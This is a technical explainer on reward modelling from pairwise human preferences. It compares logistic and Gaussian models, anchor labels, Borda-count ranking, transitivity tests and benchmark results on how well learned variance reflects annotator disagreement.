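The time an annotator takes to choose could also help separate the margin from the noise. Psychologists often model a quick decision as evidence that drifts towards one option while fluctuating at random, with the person deciding when it reaches a boundary on either side. Let v be the drift rate, n² the variance of the fluctuations per unit time, and B the distance to each boundary. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2vB/n²), and the average decision time is (B/v) tanh(vB/n²).

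With B equal to 1, a drift of 0.20 and an n of 1 give a 60% chance of choosing the better option and an average decision time of 0.99. Raising the drift to 0.81 and n to 2 cuts the average time to 0.25 but leaves the chance at 60%, so the votes would look identical.

This works only if the boundary is the same for every pair, because otherwise a hasty annotator would look like a noisy one. For long responses, reading time could also hide most of the difference in decision time. Also, n describes how one person's judgment fluctuates. Two groups with firm, opposite opinions would both decide quickly, so a fast, even split would show that people disagree but not how far apart their values are.

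### Two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues add judgments of single responses. An anchor label records whether a response's latent utility reaches a fixed threshold, and they use two thresholds, so the labels amount to grading the response as bad, normal or good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower, the Gaussian model gives the probability of passing each one as

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s),

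where r is the mean and s the standard deviation. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal deviates for these probabilities. The two equations then have exactly one solution:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 10% of people call a response "bad", 60% call it "normal" and 30% call it "good". The response then passes the thresholds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The corresponding deviates are 1.28 and −0.52, so s ≈ 2/1.81 ≈ 1.11 and r ≈ −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 ≈ 0.42.

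The developer would need at least two thresholds, however many responses they had, because one threshold fixes the shift and the gap between two sets the scale. With only one, multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from that threshold by the same constant would leave both the anchor probabilities and the preference probabilities unchanged. As with the graded comparisons, "good" has to mean the same thing on every prompt.

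The position of the thresholds also affects how precisely s can be estimated. If the thresholds in the example were −0.1 and 0.1, the response would pass them with probabilities 0.68 and 0.61. Only 7% of the grades would fall between them, and a small error in either probability would greatly change the estimate of s. Very extreme thresholds also make the estimate imprecise, because almost everyone gives the same label. Even with thresholds at −1 and 1, labels from 100 people would give s a standard error of about 0.12. A developer with only one pair of labels per response has to rely on the network to combine evidence from similar responses.

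### The convergence result

Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of data by adding the anchor loss, weighted by w, to the preference loss. To prove that the estimates converge, they first show that the anchor loss rises at least in proportion to the squared errors in the mean and the log standard deviation.

The argument assumes that the true means and log standard deviations are bounded, which keeps the anchor probabilities away from 0 and 1. A small error in the two probabilities then implies a small error in r and log s. The excess anchor loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the three grades. By a standard inequality, it is at least half the squared distance between them, so a small excess loss implies a small error in r and log s.

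The error in the two estimated functions then shrinks as n^(−k/(2k + d)), where n is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of anchored responses, k is again the smoothness of the functions, and d is the dimension of the embedding. This matches the best possible rate for estimating a smooth function from noisy data. With k = 2 and a thousand-dimensional embedding, doubling the data reduces the bound by only 0.14%, so the theorem has the same practical weakness as the convergence result for the logistic model.

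In this proof, the comparisons contribute nothing to identification. Genuine anchor labels would identify the mean and variance on their own. To show that the data determine the two functions, the proof uses only one fact about the average preference loss, that the true functions minimise it. In the bound, the comparisons only increase the error. They add a random error proportional to 1/w and multiply by √(1 + 1/w) the error from approximating the true functions with a limited family of curves. The comparisons may well improve the estimates in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

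Fang and colleagues ran a simulation that matches the theory's assumptions. They represented prompts and responses as random lists of ten numbers, assigned each response a true mean and standard deviation, and simulated several votes per pair. For each anchored response, they drew a latent utility from its true distribution and recorded which thresholds it passed. Over 20 random seeds, the model with two anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations better than the Gaussian model without anchors. It still did better when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

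With human judgments, comparisons and anchor labels can imply different variances, a difficulty that the simulation leaves out. In the earlier example, an annotator's general attitude to a topic cancels in comparisons, so the votes fit two variances that add up to 2. Anchor labels would give a variance of 10 for each response, so no single set of variances can fit both. The variances from anchor labels better measure how much people disagree about a response, but predicting votes requires the ones from comparisons.

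### Anchors from one judge's score

Fang and colleagues made anchor labels from automatic scores because their four preference datasets had no suitable ones. One version of the labels used an existing reward model from Skywork. In the others, DeepSeek language models scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, and Fang and colleagues combined the six scores into a weighted sum. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so about a quarter of the responses counted as bad and a quarter as good.

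These labels are not a sample of opinions from a population. The reward model gives each response one score, and Fang and colleagues set the judges' sampling temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from their answers. Each response therefore passes a threshold with probability 0 or 1, and the formulas for r and s have no finite solution with a positive standard deviation. If a response in the middle group has a mean between the thresholds, its anchor loss keeps falling as s shrinks towards zero.

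Suppose everyone in one population agrees about a response, while a second population is divided over it. The judge's score and the anchor labels are the same in both cases, so the labels alone cannot identify disagreement among people.

The network can still learn a positive variance from the judge's labels, because it cannot predict the judge's score perfectly. Suppose it cannot distinguish between a hundred responses, of which the judge puts 10 in the bad group, 60 in the normal group and 30 in the good group. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the anchor loss is smallest at a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 1.11. A single response that divided a hundred people in those proportions would give the same values. But here the variance measures how hard the judge is to predict, so it can be positive even if every person agrees about every response.

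The judge's labels could help indirectly by fixing the means. If they place two responses 1 unit apart and people split 60 to 40, S must be 3.95, but if people split 90 to 10, S must be 0.78. The votes would then identify the noise in the pair, provided the judge's score matches the average human opinion. But the same variance output also has to fit the judge's labels, which pull it towards how unpredictable the judge is. Fang and colleagues gave the anchor loss a weight of 0.1, which limits this pull but does not remove it. They also discarded pairs with an exactly even split, which could have been strong evidence of disagreement with the means fixed.

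The anchored models generally scored better on benchmarks than the unanchored Gaussian model, but an outside judge also supplies information about quality, so the scores cannot show that the variance is correct. A more direct test would apply two thresholds to individual human ratings, such as the five-point ratings in HelpSteer2. The resulting labels would differ between annotators whenever their opinions did.

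## When unequal noise changes the scores and their order

A model that assumes equal noise can put two responses in the wrong order even with unlimited votes. In one example, the latent utilities of three responses to the same prompt follow the Gaussian model. Response a has a slightly higher mean utility than b but a much larger variance, and c has the lowest mean.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
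|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0.3 |

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the logistic model's best-fitting scores are 1.77 for b, 1.33 for a and 0 for c. The equal-variance probit model gives 1.10, 0.80 and 0 in probit units. The next table compares both models' predictions with the actual win rates.

| Pair | Actual rate | Logistic prediction | Equal-variance probit prediction |
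|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 52.6% | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| a over c | 65.5% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| b over c | 99.1% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Both models put b first, although a has the higher mean and wins a majority against each of the others. Both assume equal noise, but a's standard deviation is ten times b's. Since the two models give the same wrong order, the cause is this shared assumption rather than the shape of the curve.

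### Ranking by average win rate

At the best logistic fit, each response's expected win total equals its actual one. When annotators compare every pair equally often, this fact determines the order of the scores. Let W(x) be the sum of response x's win rates against all the others, and define

G(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y)),

where the sum runs over every response y, including x itself. The term for x is σ(0), or ½, so the condition on win totals becomes

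G(r(x)) = W(x) + ½.

G is the same function for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher win total. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this theorem that also covers training with a penalty on squared scores. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after the voting rule.

In the example, b wins 73.2% of its comparisons on average, a wins 59.1% and c wins 17.7%. Response a loses its lead because of its results against c. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a would beat c 99.8% of the time, but its standard deviation of 3 cuts that to 65.5%. If the means stay the same, b takes the lead once a's standard deviation passes about 1.1. With its standard deviation still at 3, a would need a mean of about 1.96 to come first.

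Noise pulls every win rate towards one half, so it lowers a response's win rate against weaker opponents and raises it against stronger ones. If we add a fourth response d with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a beats d 33% of the time and b almost never does. The average win rate is now 50.5% for a and 48.8% for b, so the logistic model now ranks a above b, although neither response has changed.

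Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on their synthetic responses, which are numbers between 0 and 1, with a coin flip deciding the value of any response at 0.8 or above. The scores from an ordinary logistic model closely followed the Borda count but differed greatly from the average values. For example, a response at 0.9 has an average value of 0.9 but wins only half its comparisons, the same as an uncontroversial response at 0.4.

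The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model shares features between responses, so it follows the Borda count only approximately. The equal-variance probit model does not follow it exactly either, because it gives lopsided pairs more weight. If a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 70% and b beats c 90%, then a and b have equal win totals and equal logistic scores, but the probit model puts b ahead by about 0.02.

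Switching to the classifier that Sun and colleagues proposed would not help, since it also ranks responses by Borda count.

### Equal noise preserves the order of the means

The Borda theorem also explains why the logistic model recovers the order of the means when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Suppose a has a higher mean than b. Because their noise has the same distribution, a beats any third response at least as often as b does. It also beats b more than half the time, provided that small differences between the errors are possible. So a has the higher win total and, by the Borda theorem, the higher score. The noise need not be logistic, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give uniform and normal noise as examples.

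This proof relies on the Borda theorem, so it also needs equally frequent comparisons. Without them, the wrong link can reverse an order even when the noise is equal. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for the difference between any two errors, and responses c, d, a and b have means of 0, 1.05, 2 and 2.1. Annotators compare only a with c, b with d, and d with c. The logistic model converts the gap of 2 between a and c into a margin of 3.76. It converts the two gaps of 1.05 between b and c into margins of 1.76 each, or 3.52 in total. It therefore puts a above b, although b has the higher mean. The equal-variance probit model would recover both means exactly.

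When the noise is unequal, the logistic model can fail to order responses by their means, even if the majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a non-Gaussian example. Response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time, so the majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. But b wins 65% of its comparisons overall and a wins only 60%, so the logistic model ranks b first.

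Too little data can also produce a wrong order. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyRank* that Bradley-Terry rankings of robot control policies can have high error rates when there are few trials. Their method measures each policy's performance on sampled tasks, without human comparisons, and tests the differences between the averages. Developers of reward models have no such direct measurement unless annotators rate responses one at a time.

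### The choice of pairs

If no set of scores can match all the win rates, the logistic fit is a compromise that depends on how the data were collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the logistic loss is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset.

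The table shows what happens to the three responses when annotators compare only some of the pairs. The win rates are the same in every row.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1.33 | 1.77 | 0 |
| a with b, and b with c | 4.78 | 4.68 | 0 |
| a with c, and b with c | 0.64 | 4.68 | 0 |
| a with b, and a with c | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0 |

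When the dataset contains only two of the three pairs, the logistic model fits the votes perfectly, so a developer would see no sign of a problem in any of the last three rows. But a's lead over c is 4.78 in one of those rows and 0.64 in the other two. When the dataset contains all three pairs, a gets the highest score only if annotators compare a with b more than about 6.35 times as often as they make each of the other two comparisons.

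This matters because developers seldom sample pairs evenly. For example, Christiano and colleagues picked pairs on which their networks' predictions disagreed. As a policy improves during training, it produces fewer weak responses, so new comparisons are more often between good responses. The example with response d showed that comparison with stronger responses benefits the divisive response. The logistic scores can therefore shift between rounds of data collection even if nobody's opinion changes.

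A good fit can also come from the way a developer builds the pairs. Some developers take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two responses are independent given the prompt, the logistic model describes the data exactly. The score of a response is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models produce it. A response that the strong model produces four times as often as the weak model gets a score of 1.39. No annotator judges these pairs, so the fit is not evidence that people's judgments have equal noise.

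### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any model with equal noise has this property, whatever its link function, because the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two margins, neither of which is negative. Unequal noise can violate it. In the example, a would have to beat c at least 99.1% of the time, but the actual rate is 65.5%.

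The Gaussian model can break this rule because each pair has its own combined standard deviation S. It still satisfies a weaker rule, moderate stochastic transitivity, under which a must beat c at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which a beats b and b beats c. This holds because S(a,c) is never larger than S(a,b) + S(b,c). If the margins between a and b and between b and c are each at least z times their own S, the margin between a and c is at least z times S(a,c). In the example, a beats c 65.5% of the time, which is more than the smaller of the other two rates, 52.6%.

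Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. If a beats c 95% of the time, some equal-noise model can fit the votes. If a beats c 75% of the time, no equal-noise model can fit them, but a Gaussian model in which a has a large variance can. If a beats c 50% of the time, neither kind of model can fit them.

The test works in one direction only, because votes can pass it even when the noise is unequal or the logistic model fits badly. In the earlier case, a beat b and b beat c by 60 to 40, but a beat c by 90 to 10. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so an equal-noise model with some unusual curve could explain them.

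In the example, about 15 votes on each pair would usually show that b beats c more often than a does. Detecting the violation also requires evidence that a beats b, because the three rates would break no rule if b were the favourite in that contest. Establishing a's 52.6% majority takes roughly 2,200 votes, for a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of success. If a's mean were 2 instead of 1.2, a would beat b 63% of the time and about 90 votes would be enough.

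A Gaussian model that matches the exact win rates always puts a first, because it gives the higher mean to whichever response wins the direct contest. But a's majority over b is so narrow that, with only 100 votes on that pair, b would get more votes than a about 30% of the time, and the Gaussian model would then put b first too. The logistic ranking is more stable in this case, but it wrongly puts b first.

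### Evidence from chatbot votes

Typical reward-modelling datasets contain no triples to test. A chatbot arena does, because people vote on the same pairs of language models many times. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tests such votes with a stricter condition that applies to the logistic model. Write ℓ(a,b) for the log-odds that a beats b. A set of logistic scores exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons:

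ℓ(a,b) + ℓ(b,c) + ℓ(c,a) = 0.

In the three-response example, the sum is 0.11 + 4.68 − 0.64, or about 4.1.

Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the fitted logistic model, the remainder averaged 2.5% from sampling noise alone and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

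The votes depart slightly from any single set of logistic scores, by 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The evidence for this misfit weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Each entrant in the arena is a language model whose results are averaged over thousands of prompts. Noise may vary far more between single responses than between models, but these data do not measure that variation.

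Unequal variance is only one possible cause of the misfit, and Xing attributes it instead to how much attention judges give each comparison. Some differences between responses, such as an incoherent sentence, are easy to spot, while others, such as a subtle factual error, take effort. In this account, the log-odds equal βΔ plus a term for habits and first impressions. Here Δ is the difference in reward that a careful judge would see, and β measures how much attention the comparison gets.

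Suppose the careful rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.4 for a against b, 0.2 for a against c and 2 for b against c. The log-odds are then 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so a beats each of the others 60% of the time and b beats c 88% of the time. The logistic model again puts b first. A Gaussian model could fit these votes almost perfectly by assigning a very large variance to a. It would recover the right order, but a would look divisive even though every careful judge agrees that it is the best. A risk-averse score would then penalise a because its merits are hard to see.

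### Whether the mean is the right target

If a's noise consists of mistakes, ranking b first is an error, because more careful annotators would prefer a. If the noise reflects real differences between people, b can reasonably be ranked first, because it is nearly as good as a on average and almost everyone prefers it to c. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or a robust aggregate.

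These targets differ in the Pell Grant example, where 80% of students value the information about the grant at −1, 20% value it at 9, and everyone values an answer without it at 0. Including the information gives a higher average value, 1 rather than 0, but a majority would vote to leave it out. A personalised chatbot would include it only for the students who need it, raising the average to 1.8. Part of the conflict therefore exists only because the reward model does not take into account who is asking.

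A rule that protects the worst-off group gives no clear answer because it depends on the groups' starting levels, which comparisons do not identify. The rule would omit the information if both groups start level and include it if low-income students start 9 points behind.

The argument for maximising the average is that it counts how much people care. A small benefit to many students should not outweigh a large loss to a few, and maximising the average gives a randomly chosen student the best expected outcome. But it requires a common unit for different people's values, and it can let the people with the strongest preferences determine the result. If 1% of users valued an answer at 200 and everyone else valued it at −1, its average would still be positive, at about 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

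The Borda count limits this influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the share of responses that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. Each person's share is at most 1, however strongly they feel. Suppose the chatbot has five possible answers and low-income students rank the one about the grant first. If high-income students rank it last, it beats an average of 20% of the other answers. If they rank it third, it beats 60%, which is better than a typical answer. The logistic model can therefore favour a minority's answer when the majority is nearly indifferent, but only if annotators also compare it with other answers that show whether the majority's dislike is mild or strong.

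The rule also encourages tactical voting. An annotator who wants b to finish ahead of a can vote for c over a, even if they think a is better, because every loss lowers a's total. Other voting rules can be computed from the same win rates. Copeland's rule, for instance, ranks responses by how many opponents they beat by a majority, so it puts a first in the three-response example. However, it requires a reliable majority for every pair, which sparse datasets do not provide.

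Noise in individual votes can carry some information about strength of feeling. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far an alignment method falls short of the best average utility, and finds that logistic noise can reduce this shortfall. It raises the grant answer's share of the votes from 20% to 41.5%, because students who value the information at −1 still choose that answer 27% of the time. The effect soon levels off, so raising the minority's value from 9 to 90 would barely change the share. With many votes from one person, a developer could fully recover that person's utilities. With only one anonymous vote from each of many people, according to the paper, there is no hope of sorting users into groups and estimating a reward for each.

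### Fitting one reward to varied annotators

In some recent theory, annotators share a single reward but differ in how closely they follow it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* assumes that an annotator with characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers a to b with probability σ(k(x)m), where m is the shared margin and k(x) is the annotator's scale. Scales varied in a task that Xing reanalysed, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive.

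Doubling every reward and halving every scale would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the model needs a fixed reference. Its scale is therefore a known function of x plus a learned combination of features. If the known function is the constant 1, for example, an annotator whose features are all zero has a scale of 1, and everyone else's scale is relative to that.

The loss is convex in the reward for fixed scales and in the scales for a fixed reward, but not in both together. The training algorithm therefore alternates between one gradient step on the reward and one on the scales. The paper proves that this algorithm converges and derives confidence intervals for the rewards, which describe model uncertainty rather than disagreement. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that training starts close enough to the true values, and that the reward and the scales interact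 only weakly in the loss.

This model suits annotators who differ in care or skill, but it fits the Pell Grant example badly. One reward can match both groups on that question if the information is worth 1, low-income students have a scale of 9 and high-income students have a scale of −1. But each annotator keeps the same scale on every topic, so the model would then predict that high-income students also prefer the worse answer on every other question, including questions of plain fact. The paper describes annotators with zero or negative scales as non-expert or even adversarial, a description that would not suit the high-income students, who are 80% of the group.

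*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives each annotator a separate utility function and examines how well any single reward can fit the pooled votes. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. No reward can reproduce this cycle, and the best logistic fit gives all three responses the same score. The Gaussian reward model can't reproduce it either, because it always predicts that a majority will prefer the response with the higher mean. Learned variance can therefore account for a divisive response, but not for groups whose combined rankings form a cycle.

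The paper splits the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model falls short of perfect predictions, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the network cannot tell apart, and the agreement cost comes from votes that no single score can fit. The paper proves a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the squared loop sums from Xing's test. For the cycle above, a network that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057 per pair. If the network cannot distinguish a from c, their results against b average to an even split. The agreement cost then falls to zero and the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

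In experiments on simulated votes, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so the paper concludes that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one. But if each embedding contains all the information in the smaller ones, as the theory assumes, the best possible fit cannot get worse with size, because a reward built on the larger embedding could ignore the extra detail and match the smaller one's loss. Disagreement between annotators alone therefore cannot produce an intermediate optimum, which must come from how the researchers fitted or estimated the rewards.

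## Whether learned variance tracks human disagreement

A learned variance measures disagreement only if it is larger for responses that divide people more. Accuracy at predicting choices is weak evidence of this, because the Gaussian model always predicts that most people will prefer the response with the higher mean. The variances can therefore affect accuracy only by changing the means the network learns. Better tests use data in which the researchers set the noise, or pairs on which several annotators voted.

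### A noisy region with a known location

Siththaranjan and colleagues were the first to test whether learned variance tracks disagreement. They used synthetic responses, represented by numbers between 0 and 1, where a coin flip decides the value of any response from 0.8 up. The models that learn a distribution correctly gave high variances to the responses above 0.8.

The noise in this test is unusually easy to find. A response at 0.9 wins half its comparisons against a response at 0.1, and also half against one at 0.7. Only a large variance can explain win rates that don't depend on the opponent's quality. But this pattern gives little information about how large the variance is. The true standard deviation at 0.9 is 0.9. A Gaussian model with that standard deviation and a mean of 0.4 would predict win rates between 33% and 67% against the responses below 0.8. With the same mean, a standard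 deviation of 9 would predict rates between 48% and 52%, which is closer to the actual 50%. The test therefore shows that the models can find where the noise is, but not that they can estimate its size.

### Explained variance on Anthropic's data

The same researchers then used an Anthropic dataset of human choices between responses. Annotators were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When a model is trained on both halves together, the instruction is hidden context because the training data doesn't include it. If learned variance detects hidden context, it should be higher for the combined data than for either half.

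The measure used is the ratio of the variance of the means to the total variance. This ratio is lower when the model attributes more of the variation to hidden context.

| Training data | Mean-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models gave the combined data the lowest value, as predicted. The values themselves are hard to interpret. On the helpfulness data, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation under the mean-variance model and 37% under the categorical model, although both were trained on the same votes.

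The ratio of 0.89 also looks too high. If the means were normally distributed, every response were equally noisy, and the two responses in a pair differed as much as two random responses from the dataset, annotators would choose the response with the higher mean 89% of the time. An ordinary logistic model trained on the helpfulness data matched the annotators' choices on only 72.6% of test pairs. Some of that gap may be the logistic model's error, and the mean-variance model may be overconfident. But the ratio also includes differences between the means of different prompts, which the comparisons don't measure, and these could account for much of the "explained" variation.

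The drop to 0.53 is similarly weak evidence, because combining the halves mixes two collections of conversations as well as two instructions, and doubles the amount of data. Pooling two collections that annotators had labelled under one instruction would have shown how much of the drop comes from these other changes. Each pair also has only one label, so nobody could check whether the responses with high variances were the ones people disagreed about.

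### What counts as a diverging preference

*Diverging Preferences* made that check possible by releasing the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. HelpSteer2's annotators rated single responses, so the researchers converted the ratings into choices, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They also restored the HelpSteer2 pairs that the original release left out because annotators disagreed too much.

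A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them significantly preferred one. For example, a pair counts if one annotator significantly prefers a, one slightly prefers b and two call a tie, but not if two slightly prefer a and two slightly prefer b. A stricter category, which requires a significant preference on each side, covers 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Overall agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

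Models with a single score barely reflected these disagreements. One such model, trained by regression on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the strictly diverging pairs, which were the most contested.

### Two scores for each reward model

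The researchers trained several kinds of reward model on each dataset, all starting from Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They measured preference accuracy against every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote. No model can score 100% on this measure, since a pair on which annotators split three to one allows at most 75%.

The other measure, the AUROC, describes how well a model identifies the significantly diverging pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a more divisive score than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, the researchers treated a small margin as the sign of disagreement. For the mean-variance models they used

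|r(a) − r(b)| − λ(s(a) + s(b)),

where a lower value means a more divisive pair and λ is a constant that they tuned on 500 other examples. Take the two pancake recipes with a margin of 0.25 and the two abortion answers with a margin of 2.5, and give each response a standard deviation of 0.71 and 7.07 respectively. With λ at 1, the recipes score −1.2 and the abortion answers −11.6, so the formula correctly marks the second pair as more divisive. The margins alone would have put them the other way round.

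| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Logistic, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, plain choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, graded choices | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier on individual ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

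The mean-variance model trained on graded choices matches the logistic model's accuracy and is better at finding contested pairs. This is the best evidence that a learned variance contains information about human disagreement, but it is still far from a precise measure. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.615 means that if a developer flagged the 11% of MultiPref pairs rated most divisive, about 19% of them would be truly contested, compared with 11% of randomly chosen pairs.

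The test sets are also small. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref pairs are contested, that is about 55 pairs, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. The result of 0.615 is clearly better than guessing, but the difference between 0.582 and 0.573 on HelpSteer2 could easily be chance.

### Large margins as a sign of disagreement

The logistic models have AUROCs below 0.5, which means they tended to give diverging pairs larger margins than other pairs. This is probably partly due to how diverging pairs are defined. Two nearly identical answers have a small margin, but they seldom count as diverging because people seldom feel strongly about them.

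This matters for the comparison because a developer could reverse the rule and treat a large margin as the sign of disagreement. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that returns a single score, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref. Reversing the rule would raise it to 0.600, close to the 0.615 of the best mean-variance model. The logistic model trained on all votes would reach 0.562, slightly above the mean-variance model trained on plain choices. The mean-variance models had a constant tuned on development data, whereas the single-score models had to use a rule that turned out to be backwards.

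On HelpSteer2, however, no single-score model would get above 0.52 with the rule reversed. The variance seems to add something there, although the mean-variance models lead by only about 0.06.

### Why the training labels matter

The plain mean-variance model uses the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, and its accuracy was close to chance. This is probably a failure of training, not of the Gaussian model in general. In their experiments on the combined Anthropic data, a mean-variance model matched annotators' choices on 68.4% of helpfulness pairs and a logistic model on 68.2%.

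The better model differs in its labels, its loss and its treatment of correlated errors. The graded labels may matter most, because the AUROC compares pairs from different prompts, and graded labels with fixed cut-offs put all prompts on a common scale. Labels that record only which response was preferred don't fix each prompt's scale, so they don't fix the size of the divisiveness score either.

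The classifier's result fits this explanation. Trained on individual ratings, it had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2 at the cost of slightly lower accuracy.

*Diverging Preferences* also used this classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The researchers averaged the predicted divisiveness of five leading models' answers to each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and another 8 prompts were underspecified. Differences over refusal had accounted for only about 5% of the disagreements they classified by hand in the two datasets, far less than differences in preferred length. The classifier may therefore be better at detecting disputes over refusals than the more common disputes over style, though WildBench may contain more requests that models refuse.

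### Logistic and Gaussian models on four datasets

In 2026, Fang and colleagues made a broader comparison, training Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on soft labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, so a variance learned from them would measure disagreement among those models rather than among people.

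The tests used two benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2025) contains pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. PPE-P consists of human preferences drawn from 16,038 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models (Frick, Li and colleagues, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*).

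The table gives accuracy in eight of the settings. The anchored model is the version that takes its anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model used as a judge.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench: logistic | Gaussian | Anchored | PPE-P: logistic | Gaussian | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
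| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 60.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.4% |

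The plain Gaussian model is no better than the logistic one. On RewardBench, it scores higher in four settings and lower in four, and averages 0.4 points higher. On PPE-P, it scores higher in three, lower in four and the same in one, and averages 0.3 points lower. Fang and colleagues report that Gaussian and logistic models also performed comparably in Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*.

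### Calibration

Predicted probabilities are a fairer test of the variance than accuracy. Fang and colleagues report the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the preferred response. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts one half gets 0.693. On each benchmark, the Gaussian model has a lower cross-entropy than the logistic model in three of the six settings with 1B and 8B models, and a higher one in the other three. The largest difference on RewardBench is with HelpSteer3 and the 1B model, where the Gaussian model gets 0.96 and the logistic model gets 0.81.

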